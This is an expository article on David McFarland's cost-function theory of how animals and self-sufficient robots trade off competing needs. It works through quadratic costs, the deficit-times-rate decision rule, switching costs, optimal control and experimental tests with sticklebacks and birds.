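# McFarland's self-sufficient robots and the cost-function theory of motivational trade-offs

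## The problem: several needs and one body

The cost-function theory of motivational trade-offs is an account of how animals divide their time among competing needs. The Oxford ethologist David McFarland developed it with several co-workers from the 1970s onward. He described an animal as a point moving in a space of needs, and its choices as those that minimize a quantity called the cost. In the 1990s he applied the theory to robots that have to do useful work and find their own fuel.

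Pfeifer and Scheier (1999), in *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of their textbook on intelligence, describe a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office building and earns its owner a little money on each can. Driving drains the battery, and the robot can't collect cans while it recharges at a charging station. It ends up stranded if it charges too little, but if it charges too much, the cans accumulate until it could not clear them even by working every minute it is away from the charger. Pfeifer and Scheier call this backlog an irrecoverable deficit. They call a robot self-sufficient if it can avoid such deficits and so keep itself going over long periods without outside help.

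A hungry and thirsty zebra standing on grass, some way from a water hole, can't graze and walk to the water at the same time. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, begins with a zebra in much this position and adds a predator lurking nearby, so that standing motionless becomes a serious option too. Tyrrell calls the zebra's problem action selection, which means choosing, at each moment, the most appropriate of all the actions the animal can perform. He adds that it can equally be seen as a problem of dividing up time.

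The robot's problem is to decide how much energy to take on before starting work and how far to let its store run down before going back for more (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008, *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*).

A fixed ranking of needs fails whichever need comes first. If charging always comes before work, the robot leaves the station with a full battery but returns after ten metres because the battery is no longer full. If work always comes first, the robot works until its battery is empty. The standard solution is a threshold: the robot works until its charge falls below, say, a fifth of capacity, then refuels. This keeps plenty of robots running, but a fifth may be too low when the charger is at the far end of the building and higher than necessary when it is across the hall. A robot with a quarter of its charge left will also drive past an unoccupied charger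 without stopping. Wawerla and Vaughan add that designers generally have the robot charge fully at every visit, which may also be a mistake, since charging takes time away from work and some work loses value with delay.

The zebra would do no better with a ranking of its needs. If water always came before food, it would leave good grass whenever it was slightly thirsty, walk to the water hole, drink, walk back, eat a few mouthfuls and set off again. A ranking ignores how hungry or thirsty the animal is, how far it must walk and how dangerous the walk would be. The philosopher David Spurrett makes the general point in *The Descent of Preferences* (2018) that actions use up an animal's energy, water, salt and time, expose it to predators and keep it from doing other things. The benefits are just as mixed, from calories and rest to matings and nest sites. Both the losses and the benefits keep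 changing.

(Fixed priorities are sometimes perfectly good. The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, explains why: during laying the slug releases a hormone that inhibits movement of the mouth. One need simply overrides the other. That works because there is hardly a circumstance in which a slug would do well to eat its own clutch. Hunger and thirst don't stand in that relation.)

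The limited size of stomachs and batteries also matters, because a store that fills up forces an animal or robot to choose between its needs again and again. In the early 1960s the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot called the Fungus Eater, alone on a distant planet, which collects uranium ore, lives on a local fungus and dies if its fungus store runs out. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, noticed that Toda had put no upper limit on the store. With an unlimited store, the robot could gather all its fungus first and then collect ore for the rest of its life, so it would face only one decision.

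### The vocabulary

McFarland uses "motivation" to mean everything about an animal's bodily state and its perception of its surroundings that affects what it will do next. The term does not imply a feeling. A deficit is the difference between an internal variable, such as body water or battery charge, and its best level.

A motivational state space has one axis for each factor that affects choice. For hunger and thirst alone, it is a plane with the food deficit on the horizontal axis and the water deficit on the vertical axis. The animal's current state is a point on this plane, and its behaviour over a day moves the point along a path. Eating moves the point left while thirst increases, and drinking moves it down while hunger increases. If the animal does neither, the point drifts away from the origin, where both deficits are zero.

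The lethal boundary of the state space is the limit beyond which the animal dies or the robot stops working. Not every axis needs one. In Wawerla's adaptation of the scheme to robots, some variables, such as money earned, can grow without limit. A full battery is also a limit, but trying to charge past it only wastes time.

Cost is the risk or loss that comes with being in a certain state and doing a certain activity. A dehydrated zebra risks dying of thirst, but drinking where lions wait is also risky. A cost function assigns a cost to each combination of state and activity in a given environment. The environment matters because the same water deficit is much more dangerous in a desert than beside a river. A robot's costs must also include its owner's losses, because a robot that never leaves its charger is quite safe but a bad investment. Wawerla mentions Pfeifer's version of the Fungus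 Eater, which faces unemployment if it collects ore too slowly.

Behaviour is optimal when no other course open to the agent would have had a lower total cost. The outcome may still be bad, since in a drought the optimal course may be to lose weight slowly. Calling behaviour optimal also does not imply that the agent worked out what to do.

The goal function is the quantity that an individual's behaviour actually minimises or maximises. It may differ from the true cost function, which depends on the environment. For example, zebras moved to an island without lions might keep drinking in a hurry, as if the water's edge were still dangerous.

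### The people

According to Oxford University Press, one of his publishers, McFarland became University Reader in Animal Behaviour at Oxford in 1974, retired in 2000, and then spent two years as Professor of Biological Robotics at the University of the West of England. With the zoologist Richard Sibly he published *The behavioural final common path* in 1975, on how competing tendencies lead to a single activity, and a paper on the fitness of behaviour sequences in 1976. With the biologist Alasdair Houston he wrote *Quantitative Ethology* (1981), the book-length treatment of the state-space approach. By then the theory had a definite cost function and a decision rule.

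McFarland extended his work to machines with Thomas Bösser. In *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots* (1993), they analysed animals, humans and autonomous robots as control systems with several tasks. McFarland and Emmet Spier then studied the repeated cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (1997). In a companion paper that year, they argued that researchers studying decisions should give an agent two resources to manage, because one is too few to be instructive.

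Wawerla disputes this last claim. He argues that the difficulty comes from the number of mutually exclusive actions, and gives the example of a robot that feeds on fungus and also collects it for its owner. The robot has only one resource to consider, yet it must still decide when to leave a dwindling patch for a fresh one. This is a real decision, but it only requires comparing one amount of fungus with another. A robot that needs both food and water also needs a way to settle how much water is worth how much food, which is the purpose of a common measure.

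### What behaviour achieves and what produces it

Tyrrell distinguishes the action selection problem from the mechanisms that might solve it. The problem is what an animal ought to do, given that it has to survive and reproduce. For a zebra, this includes how best to divide its day between grass and water. An action selection mechanism is a device, such as whatever operates inside the zebra, that takes in stimuli and puts out a chosen action. Many different mechanisms might handle the same problem about equally well.

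McFarland and Bösser relied heavily on this separation. In *Tin men in pinnies* (1995), a review of their book for Times Higher Education, Benedict St Johnston reports that they start from the view that intelligence is a property of a system's behaviour in a particular environment, not of the system itself. Their example is a household robot that divides its time between recharging, doing the dishes and cleaning floors and windows. On this view, the robot needs no sophisticated reasoning if simple, well-adapted mechanisms get the work done.

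People find it surprisingly hard to keep a description of behaviour separate from the mechanism that produces it. Pfeifer and Scheier illustrate this with a friend who gets up from a cafeteria table to go to class. An onlooker will say that he is avoiding a chair, then heading for the exit, then going to class. The onlooker chose these divisions and could have chosen finer ones, such as left leg forward, then right leg forward. It would be a mistake to conclude that the friend has an internal module for each. The same caution applies to trade-offs. The sea slug behaves as if it placed a high value on its eggs because a hormone keeps its mouth still.

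### Four things called a common currency

An agent that trades hunger against thirst in an orderly way behaves as though it measured both on a single scale. Biologists, psychologists and economists call such a scale a common currency, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Spurrett compares two well-known statements. In 1986 the biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston wrote that explaining behaviour by its evolutionary advantage requires a common currency for costs and benefits. They were writing about consequences for fitness. Ten years later the psychologists Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover wrote that orderly choice requires the utility of all competing resources to be "represented on a single, common dimension", by which they meant something in the head of a rat.

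Spurrett divides currencies into "ultimate" ones, which describe a pattern in behaviour, and "proximal" ones, which help produce it. Splitting each group in two gives four senses of "currency", which helps with the question about feeling.

Evolutionary biologists evaluate behaviour by its effect on reproductive fitness. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, compare actions by reproductive value, roughly the reproductive success an animal can expect from its present state onward. Houston, Fromhage and McNamara, in *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour*, use the same measure to put energy reserves, the risk of injury or death and the rate of reproduction on one scale. The animal does not need access to these values. Biologists often have trouble measuring them, and Spurrett observes that their best successes rely on proxies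 such as the net rate of energy intake. These proxies work well within foraging but much less well for weighing feeding against mating or hiding from predators.

A theorist's cost function is also a common currency, one the theorist writes down so that the animal's observed choices are those that minimise it. Economists similarly infer a person's utilities from purchases, requiring only that the choices be consistent. The function may or may not track fitness. Laboratory animals will work for sweeteners with no food value, so a function fitted to their choices would assign value to something that does nothing for their survival.

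Shizgal and Conover treat the currency as a number or signal inside the agent that the agent uses to choose. Spurrett's plainest example is a conventional chess program, which generates possible positions, assigns a value to each, and plays the move that leads to the best one. For animals the evidence is less direct. Some researchers infer an internal scale of value from how orderly animals' choices are, and others say they can observe one in the brain. Another argument, which Spurrett traces back to the physiologist Charles Sherrington and also finds in McFarland and Sibly's 1975 paper, is that needs must compete for a body's single set of muscles, and a unified representation of value is a likely way of deciding between them. Each of these arguments has critics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks maintained that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations at all, which implies that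 it needs no representation of value.

The remaining candidate is a feeling. The physiologist Michel Cabanac has argued since 1971 that animals compare needs such as hunger and thirst in experience, by means of pleasure. But a feeling would be only one kind of inner signal, and others need not be felt. Hardly anyone thinks the chess program enjoys a strong position, for example. Spurrett thinks that many animals, including some insects, plausibly carry internal representations of value, which he calls preferences, and that these can function without being conscious. He also cites mountaineering, which people pursue despite a good deal of pain, as a reason to doubt that pleasure is always what motivates an agent.

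The question is whether an agent needs feelings to trade off its needs well, or whether one of the other currencies is enough. If feelings were necessary, every sound compromise between food and water would be evidence of an inner life, and the can-collecting robot would have one too once it divided its day properly. McFarland called the first possibility the hedonic model, in which the agent makes trade-offs through pleasure and displeasure, so that the quantity it maximises is explicit. In the second, the automaton model, the quantity is only implicit in the way the agent is built, and the adjustments happen automatically.

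## The quadratic cost function and the decision rule it yields, 1975 to 1981

McFarland and Sibly published *The behavioural final common path* in 1975, a year before the theory had a cost function. They borrowed the phrase from Charles Sherrington, who had called the motor neurons the final common path of the reflexes. Many reflexes can use the same muscle, and they all reach it through the same motor neurons. McFarland and Sibly applied the idea to whole activities, such as grazing, drinking and running.

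They assumed that an observer can sort an animal's behaviour into classes so that the animal never does two at once, and that the factors acting on the animal at a given moment, inside and outside its body, determine which class occurs. They considered only reversible changes, such as growing thirsty and then drinking, and left learning aside.

McFarland and Sibly used several spaces to describe how these factors lead to behaviour. Cue space represents the outside world as the animal perceives it, with axes for the strength of cues such as green grass or the smell of water. Command space represents how strongly the state of the body favours activities such as eating or drinking. Cues and commands together determine each activity's strength as a candidate. Candidate space has one axis for each of these strengths, and the animal performs the strongest candidate.

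An animal's tendency to do something can be equally strong under different combinations of internal need and external opportunity. Wahde (2007), in *Utility and rational decision-making*, illustrates this with a graph of thirst against the availability of water. Each curve, called a motivational isocline, joins the points at which the tendency to drink is equally strong. A very thirsty animal beside a trickle and a slightly thirsty one beside a lake might be on the same curve. Economists draw similar curves, called indifference curves, through combinations of goods that a buyer likes equally well.

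Isoclines for eating can be laid over isoclines for drinking. Where an eating curve crosses a drinking curve of the same strength, the tendencies to eat and drink are equal. These points form a boundary between eating and drinking, and the animal switches activity when its state crosses that boundary.

An observer could draw such a boundary even for a badly adapted animal. A zebra that never drank until it was nearly dead would have a definite boundary, but it would be in the wrong place. Determining where the boundary should lie required a measure of how well the animal was doing, which Sibly and McFarland introduced in *On the fitness of behavior sequences* (1976).

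### Why the cost rises ever faster

McFarland and Houston used the motivational state space throughout *Quantitative Ethology* (1981). The lethal boundary in this space can lie on both sides of the safe range, since, as Wawerla points out, body temperature can be fatally low or high. In Wahde's drawing of the space, the animal's path bends away from the boundary when it comes close, because evolution has generally given animals motivations that make them turn back before they reach it.

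An animal's risk of death rises as it nears the boundary, even while it is still inside. Suppose a zebra dies at a water deficit of 10 units, and that chance events before its next drink, such as a lion at the water hole or a dry stream, shift its deficit by an unpredictable amount. If these shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, a zebra with a deficit of 4 has about one chance in 740 of ending up beyond the boundary. At a deficit of 6 the chance is about one in 44, and at 8 it is nearly one in six. Going from 4 to 6 adds about two percentage points to the risk of death, while going from 6 to 8 adds almost fourteen.

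According to Wawerla, Sibly and McFarland argued for a convex cost function, meaning one that gets steeper as the deficit grows, because a variable in a more critical state should carry a higher cost. Wawerla adds that they chose the square purely for mathematical reasons. When the deficit is squared, a deficit of 2 has a cost of 4 units per hour, a deficit of 4 has a cost of 16 and a deficit of 6 has a cost of 36.

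With a convex cost, a fluctuating deficit also has a higher average cost than a steady one with the same mean. A steady deficit of 4 costs 16, while spending half the time at 2 and half at 6 costs 20 on average. This corresponds to risk aversion in economics, where a concave utility takes the place of a convex cost. Wahde points out that ethologists prefer to speak of costs where economists speak of utility, and gives the example of a potentially lethal job that pays $10,000. Someone with no money might take it, while a millionaire would have little reason to. Similarly, a drink matters less to a zebra that is hardly thirsty.

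The cost function puts death on the same scale as a slight thirst. The standard theory of utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed, likewise puts death on the same scale as small gains. Wahde notes that, under one of its axioms, a person who prefers two dollars to one, and one dollar to being killed, must accept some sufficiently tiny risk of death for the extra dollar. People make a similar trade when they drive cars to save time, even though it sounds absurd when stated in dollars. A zebra also accepts a small risk of death when it relieves a thirst that isn't about to kill it by walking to a water hole where lions hunt.

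The squared cost is large but still finite near the lethal boundary. Minimising the total cost could therefore in principle favour a path that crosses the boundary, so the theorist has to rule out such paths separately or use a cost that rises more steeply.

### Deriving the rule

Write F for the zebra's food deficit and W for its water deficit. While it has these deficits it pays a cost of F² + W² per hour, and its total cost is the sum of this over time:

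total cost = ∫ (F² + W²) dt

The zebra can choose which of its existing deficits to reduce first. An activity reduces its deficit at a rate of r times k, where r is the availability of the resource (how plentiful it is) and k is its accessibility (how fast the animal can take it in). Spier and McFarland later let accessibility depend on the tool used. Wawerla's example is a bowl of soup, which is much more accessible with a spoon than with chopsticks.

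Suppose the zebra will eat for a few minutes and drink for a few minutes, in either order. Its deficits at the end will be the same, but the order determines whether it spends the second few minutes with a smaller food deficit, because it ate first, or a smaller water deficit, because it drank first.

If the zebra eats for a short time h, its food deficit falls by r·k·h, using the values of r and k for food. The square of the deficit then falls by about 2·F·r·k·h, because the slope of F² is 2F. Drinking for the same time lowers the square of the water deficit by about 2·W·r·k·h, with the values for water. The factors 2 and h appear on both sides and cancel. With d for the deficit in question, the better activity to do first is the one with the larger product d·r·k:

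eat if d·r·k for food is greater than d·r·k for water; drink if it is smaller.

This is the d·r·k rule. McFarland and Spier later merged r and k into a single cue strength and used the resulting cue-deficit rule in robots.

Serving a need reduces its deficit and therefore its product, so the larger product eventually falls to the level of the other. If the zebra kept drinking past that point, eating would have the larger product, and if it then ate for long, drinking would. It does best by alternating in short bouts that keep the two products as nearly equal as possible.

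In general, the rule multiplies each activity's rate by the slope of the cost, or marginal cost. With a squared cost, the slope is proportional to the deficit, which is why the deficit appears in the product. If the cost were the cube of the deficit, the slope would be proportional to the square of the deficit, and the animal would have to multiply r·k by d².

### A worked example

A zebra has a food deficit of 6 and a water deficit of 4. The grass is patchy, so r is 0.5 for food and 1 for water, and k is 4 for both. Feeding therefore reduces the food deficit by 2 units an hour, and drinking reduces the water deficit by 4. For simplicity, each deficit stays constant while the zebra reduces the other.

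The zebra is hungrier than it is thirsty, but the product for food is 6 × 2 = 12 and the product for water is 4 × 4 = 16, so it should drink. Six minutes of drinking would lower its cost from 52 an hour to 48.96, while six minutes of eating would lower it only to 49.64.

After a quarter of an hour the water deficit has fallen to 3, and both products are 12. From then on the zebra keeps the water deficit at half the food deficit. Because feeding is slow, this takes about 48 minutes of eating and 12 minutes of drinking in each hour. The food deficit falls by 1.6 an hour and the water deficit by 0.8, and both reach zero after another three and three-quarter hours.

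The cost is about 12.1 for the first quarter of an hour and 56.25 for the rest, or about 68.3 in total. If the zebra drank until its thirst was gone and then ate, the total would be about 77.3, of which 36 comes from leaving the whole food deficit untouched for an hour. If it ate first, its whole water deficit would remain for three hours, and the total would be about 89.3. Each schedule contains three hours of eating and one of drinking, so the totals differ only because of the order.

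The squared cost makes the zebra stop drinking before its thirst is gone. If the cost were simply F + W, each unit removed would be worth the same at any deficit. Only the rates would matter, and the zebra should finish the water first because drinking removes four units an hour and eating removes two. It should do this even with a food deficit of 60 and a water deficit of 0.4. The same three schedules compare as follows:

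| Schedule | Total with squared deficits | Total with a linear cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drink until water is 3, then alternate | 68.3 | 19.25 |
| All water, then all food | 77.3 | 17 |
| All food, then all water | 89.3 | 23 |

(The numbers in the two columns are in different units, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

### The optimal-control argument

Swapping neighbouring bouts of eating and drinking explains the rule, but it compares only two short stretches at a time. Optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a changing system at the lowest total cost, handles the whole schedule at once. The relevant result is the maximum principle of the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin.

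If the zebra does not remove a unit of food deficit now, it will carry that unit through the rest of the schedule, and the extra cost at each later moment will be the marginal cost, 2F. The value of removing the unit now is therefore the sum of 2F over all future time. The weight of feeding is this sum multiplied by the rate at which feeding removes units, and the weight of drinking is calculated in the same way. At every moment the zebra should do the activity with the greater weight.

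In the example, the weight of drinking at the start is 52 and the weight of feeding is 51, so the zebra should drink. When the water deficit has fallen to 3, both weights are 45.

If the best schedule alternates between two activities over some period, neither weight can be greater during that period, or the zebra would do one activity only. The two weights must therefore be equal throughout:

2 × (sum of future 2F) = 4 × (sum of future 2W)

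If two quantities are equal throughout a period, they must fall at the same rate. As time passes, each sum loses the marginal cost of the moment just passed, so the left side falls at 2 × 2F and the right side at 4 × 2W. Setting these rates equal and dividing by 2 gives 2F = 4W, so the two products are equal.

The same reasoning covers the first quarter of an hour. The products are equal after that, so the two weights differ only because of this first period. The product for water is larger then, so drinking must have the larger weight. Because the squared cost is convex and the rates are constant, a schedule that meets Pontryagin's condition is the best possible.

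### What the rule assumes

A real zebra gets thirstier while it eats and hungrier while it drinks. If each deficit grows by a fixed amount an hour whatever the zebra is doing, the decision rule stays the same, because the growth is equal in either order and drops out of the comparison. But the zebra has less time to spare. Suppose its food deficit grows by 0.5 an hour and its water deficit by 1. It must then spend a quarter of its time eating and a quarter drinking to keep both deficits from growing. If a drought halved both rates of intake, this would take all of its time, and in a worse drought its deficits would grow under any rule.

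The growth does make the lethal boundary more pressing. If the zebra started with a food deficit of 6, died at 6.05, and its deficit grew by 0.4 an hour while it drank, it would be dead in seven and a half minutes, about halfway through the first drinking bout that the rule prescribes.

The derivation assumes that the needs are separable in two ways. First, serving one need must not change the other deficit beyond its usual growth. If the grass is dry and each hour of feeding adds a unit of thirst, the product for food falls by the extra thirst times the water deficit, to 12 − 4 = 8. Second, the danger of hunger must not depend on how thirsty the animal is. If a hungry zebra is also worse at surviving thirst, the cost function needs a term that combines the two deficits. The animal should still compare rates multiplied by marginal costs, but the marginal cost of hunger then includes the water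 deficit, so the simple product is no longer correct.

The zebra must also have the right rates. Suppose it behaved as though feeding removed 4 units an hour when it really removes 2. It would eat first, until its food deficit was down to 4, and then keep the two deficits equal. The total would be about 73.3, which is still better than if it finished all its drinking first. The rule can do much worse when rates change as the animal eats, because a product based on the current rate doesn't account for the grass running out.

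The products also depend on units. Food and water deficits have no natural unit in common. If a theorist measured the zebra's water in units half as large, its deficit would be 8 and its drinking rate 8 an hour, and the product would jump from 16 to 64 without any change in the zebra. The theorist therefore has to give each squared deficit a coefficient, which also multiplies the product. For water in the smaller units the coefficient is a quarter, which brings 64 back to 16. The coefficients measure how dangerous a unit of thirst is compared with a unit of hunger. In the example, the units were chosen so that both coefficients are 1.

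Multiplying every coefficient in the cost function by ten would not change any decision. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities can also be rescaled because, as Wahde explains, the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. But the ratio between the coefficients matters, because it determines how much food a given amount of water is worth. The needs can be measured on a common scale only because something has already set that ratio. In an animal this would be natural selection, perhaps with some help from learning, and in a robot it would be the designer.

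### The cost of changing activity

The last and least realistic assumption is that switching has no cost. Taken literally, the rule has the zebra alternating between grass and water infinitely often. If the water hole is some distance from the grass, each switch takes time and energy and may expose the zebra to lions. Larkin and McFarland took up this problem in *The cost of changing from one activity to another* (1978).

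Suppose each change between eating and drinking requires a walk that adds 2 units to the total cost but takes no time. Constant alternation would then be too costly. If the zebra drinks its fill and then eats its fill, it makes one change, and the total cost is 77.3 + 2 = 79.3. It can do better by drinking until its water deficit is 1.5, eating until it is full, and then finishing its drink. That takes two changes and costs 70.6 + 4 = 74.6. A third change would balance the deficits better, but the best schedule with three changes costs 69.3 + 6 = 75.3.

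In the two-change schedule, the zebra keeps drinking long after the products are equal. When it leaves the water, the product for food is 12 and the product for water is only 6. It then eats for three hours without a break, although the product for food drops below the product for water halfway through. This saves it two more trips across open ground, though an observer who didn't know about the walk might think it was behaving badly at both points.

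If the cost of changing activity rises to 10 units, the zebra should finish all its drinking before it eats, because all the possible improvements in the order would together save only about 9 units, less than the cost of one more change. A linear cost function would produce the same behaviour for a different reason. Anyone inferring an animal's cost function from its behaviour therefore needs to know its cost of changing.

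Controllers usually prevent dithering, which is rapid switching between two activities of nearly equal strength, by requiring a competing activity to exceed the current one by some margin before the animal or robot switches. The best margin depends on the cost of switching and the agent's state. In the example with a switching cost of 2, a zebra should continue its first drink until the product for food is twice the product for water, but once it is eating, it should continue until it has no hunger left. A single fixed margin would not reproduce both decisions.

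### No total cost inside the animal

A theorist has to add up costs over the whole future to show that the rule is optimal, but the zebra needs only the current deficits and rates to follow it. The future sums drop out of the derivation and leave two products to compare, so the zebra doesn't need the figure of 68.3, the figures for the schedules it didn't follow, or the weights of 52 and 51.

Dynamic programming, another way of finding optimal behaviour, works backwards from the final moment to the present. Wawerla objects that an agent using it would need perfect knowledge of itself and the world over the whole period, and would have to decide when the period ends. He thinks it very unlikely that any biological system chooses its actions this way on a large scale. The d·r·k rule avoids the difficulty as long as its assumptions hold.

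The comparison doesn't require arithmetic either. A beam resting on a pivot could make it. A weight proportional to the food deficit hangs on one side, and a weight proportional to the water deficit hangs on the other. Each weight's distance from the pivot is proportional to the rate at which the zebra could reduce that deficit. The beam tips towards the side with the larger product of weight and distance, and a switch at each end could start eating or drinking. A zebra with such a beam inside it would follow the rule, but no part of the beam would correspond to the total cost.

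Wahde gives the single-celled animal *Stentor* as an example of well-ordered choice without reasoning. It attaches itself to a rock and sweeps food into its trumpet-shaped mouth with hair-like cilia. When a harmful substance reaches it, it can turn away, reverse its cilia, contract and wait, or let go of the rock. Each response uses more energy than the one before, and *Stentor* tends to try those that use less energy first, though not always in the same order. The psychologist John Staddon accounted for this with a simple model in which each avoidance response has a strength that builds up with exposure to the substance and fades over time, while the strength of feeding stays constant. The animal does whatever is strongest at any moment. In Wahde's simulation, the model *Stentor* went through all four avoidance responses in order, and when the substance was slow to clear, it later skipped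 the milder ones and let go at once.

Wahde calls this behaviour rational because the animal always takes the option with the highest utility. A cell with no nervous system didn't calculate what would be best over the coming hours. However, Staddon's model and the d·r·k rule each have a set of strengths on one scale. An animal that followed the rule by calculating the products and comparing them would have a common scale inside it, though it would not represent the total cost.

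Whether that scale counts as an internal currency depends on how the animal makes the comparison. Spurrett requires an integrated set of states that carry information about the values of the options, and the processes that select actions must use that information. A zebra whose brain calculated the two products and chose the larger would probably meet this condition. But the same pattern of eating and drinking could come from separate reflexes that happened to keep the products roughly equal, with no stage at which one number stood for food and another for water. Spurrett mentions one reason to prefer the simpler explanation, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's 1894 principle that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain what it does.

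## Do animals minimise a cost? Tests and the objection that any behaviour would fit

Suppose a zebra leaves a water hole with a food deficit of 6 and a water deficit of 1.5. Feeding would reduce the food deficit by 2 units an hour, and drinking would reduce the water deficit by 4. Under the d·r·k rule, the zebra would switch when the two products are equal, but here they are 12 for food and 6 for water. A theorist who is sure that the zebra behaves optimally must conclude that the cost function gives thirst a coefficient twice as large as hunger's.

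The "inverse optimality approach" assumes that an animal's behaviour is the best possible and looks for the cost function that it minimises, whereas ordinary optimality theory starts from a cost function and derives the best behaviour. Grafen (2002), in *A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour*, traces the inverse approach to McFarland and Houston's 1981 book.

A theorist who overlooks the cost of switching will infer the wrong cost function. The zebra with a cost of 2 units for each walk between water and grass left the water at exactly this point, although its cost function weighted hunger and thirst equally.

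Grafen found a similar problem in research on animal welfare. Cooper and Mason had kept mink in an arena where wire corridors led to extra activity areas, and had weighted the doors to see how much effort the mink would make to get in. A mink has to push the door once per visit, however long it stays, so the door's weight does not work like the price of an item in a shop. Half an hour of eating takes one push if the mink eats in a single session, and three if it eats in ten-minute bouts. A simple model of the mink as a shopper also assumes a fixed budget, but the total effort a mink spends on doors can vary from day to day. The mink's hours are limited, and the model leaves this out.

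In Grafen's alternative, the animal chooses a repeating sequence of activities. The benefit of each activity depends on how long its bouts last and how long the gaps between them are, and the theorist leaves open what the animal maximises overall. The model contains no internal states, whereas McFarland's state space needs an axis for hunger and for each deficit, such as one of play or sleep. Hunger is easy enough to define, roughly as the amount an animal would eat if offered unlimited food now, but a deficit of play or sleep is much harder to define.

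### The cost function and the goal function

A theorist recovers the goal function in this way, not the cost function, which is a property of the environment. McFarland expected natural selection to make the two converge in a population that had lived under the same conditions for a long time. When the conditions change, the cost function changes immediately, but the goal function may take generations to adjust unless the animals can learn.

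Farmed mink are an extreme case because the farmer decides whether they breed, so almost nothing a mink does affects how many offspring it leaves. Its choices may still be orderly, and a theorist could find a function that they maximise. Grafen argues that this function may bear very little resemblance to Darwinian fitness.

It is easy to confuse whether an animal consistently minimises anything with whether it minimises its real risk. A patient observer can answer the first question from the animal's choices, but answering the second requires measuring the risk separately.

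Sibly and McCleery attempted the second with incubating gulls, in *Optimal decision rules for gulls* (1985). A gull can't feed while incubating, and neighbours may eat unguarded eggs, so the parents take turns. The sitting bird gets hungrier until its mate returns, and the mate must decide how long to stay away. Sibly and McCleery examined how different decision rules would affect a gull's fitness, so they did not derive their standard of comparison from the choices they wanted to explain. This approach is hard to apply because it requires estimating how much a missed meal harms a gull's later breeding, which field observers can't see directly.

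### Sticklebacks and water fleas

Milinski and Heller published a more direct test of the cost-function approach in 1978. They let three-spined sticklebacks attack a swarm of water fleas that was denser in some places than in others. A stickleback can feed fastest where the fleas are densest, but picking out one flea among so many takes attention, and a fish concentrating on fleas is slower to notice a predatory bird.

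Very hungry fish attacked the dense parts of the swarm and moved to sparser parts as they became less hungry. Milinski and Heller then showed hungry fish a dummy kingfisher. These fish attacked sparser parts than equally hungry fish that had seen no bird, although this meant eating more slowly. The result agreed with a mathematical model that Milinski and Heller had solved with Pontryagin's maximum principle.

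In a simplified version of such a model, x is the fish's hunger, u is the density at which it feeds, and the cost per minute is x² + c·u². The first term is the danger of being hungry. The second is the danger of being distracted, and c is larger when predators are more likely. Feeding lowers hunger at a rate proportional to u.

Feeding at a higher density costs more now but leaves less hunger to pay for later. The best density is the one at which a little more distraction would cost exactly as much as it saved. Because the distraction term is squared, its marginal cost at that density, multiplied by u, is 2c·u², so feeding must be saving the fish 2c·u² a minute in future costs. But if the fish is on the best possible course, the future total falls by exactly what the fish is paying now, which is x² + c·u². Setting the two equal gives x² = c·u², and so

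best density = x / √c

When c is 1, a fish with a hunger of 6 should feed at a density of 6, then at a density of 3 once its hunger has fallen to 3. If a kingfisher raises c to 4, the fish with a hunger of 6 should feed at a density of 3 straight away. Both predictions match the direction of the changes that Milinski and Heller observed.

The experiment rules out the idea that the fish simply maximise their rate of food intake, because they would then stay in the densest part of the swarm whether or not a bird was present. The experiment is weaker evidence for the squared cost in particular, since many other functions would also send frightened or well-fed fish to the sparse edge.

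A later experiment varied the danger by offering sticklebacks dense swarms either near a refuge or far from one. Hungry fish attacked the swarms in both places, while well-fed fish attacked them near the refuge and avoided them far from it. We would again expect this if distance from cover raises c and hunger can outweigh it.

The same formula predicts that eating should slow exponentially during a meal, because the best feeding rate is proportional to the hunger that remains. If the rate halves in the first ten minutes, it should halve again in the next ten. McCleery examined the slowing of meals in *On satiation curves* (1977). By itself, a curve of this shape is weak evidence that animals minimise a cost, because a cup of tea cools along much the same curve without minimising one.

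### Computing the cost from the future

From the 1980s onward, Houston and McNamara calculated how many offspring an animal could expect from its present state if it behaved as well as possible from then on. They worked backwards by dynamic programming, instead of choosing a cost function in advance, such as a quadratic one.

Suppose a small bird in winter needs 3 units of energy at nightfall to live until morning. If it lives, it can expect 4 more offspring, and if it dies it will have none. In each hour of daylight it can hide, which is safe and leaves its reserves unchanged, or feed in the open, which adds 1 unit but has a one-in-ten chance of getting it killed.

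At nightfall, a bird with 3 units is worth 4 offspring, and a bird with fewer is worth nothing. An hour earlier, a bird with 2 units should feed, which gives it a 0.9 probability of having 3 units by nightfall, so it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 offspring. A bird with 1 unit at that time is worth nothing because it cannot reach 3 units by nightfall. Two hours before nightfall, however, a bird with 1 unit that feeds has a 0.9 probability of having 2 units an hour later, so it is worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 offspring.

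| Energy reserves | Two hours left | One hour left | Nightfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 units | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 units | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 1 unit | 3.24 | 0 | 0 |

The cost of a deficit is now the number of expected offspring the bird loses by having it. A deficit of 2 units costs 0.76 of an offspring with two hours left and all 4 with one hour left, whereas a cost based on the squared deficit would be the same at both times. The computed cost is also not always convex, since with two hours left the first missing unit costs 0.4 of an offspring and the second only 0.36.

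The two approaches can also lead to opposite choices. Suppose the bird with 1 unit and one hour left finds a second feeding place, just as dangerous as the first, where it would get 2 units one time in five and otherwise nothing. The usual place is certain to reduce its deficit from 2 to 1, for a squared cost of 1. The gamble's average squared cost is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. A bird that minimised the squared deficit would therefore take the certain unit and die in the night. The backward calculation favours the gamble, which is worth an expected 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.72 offspring.

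Biologists call this risk-sensitive foraging and have looked for it in real animals. Korn and Bach (2015) describe the evidence as mixed in *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*.

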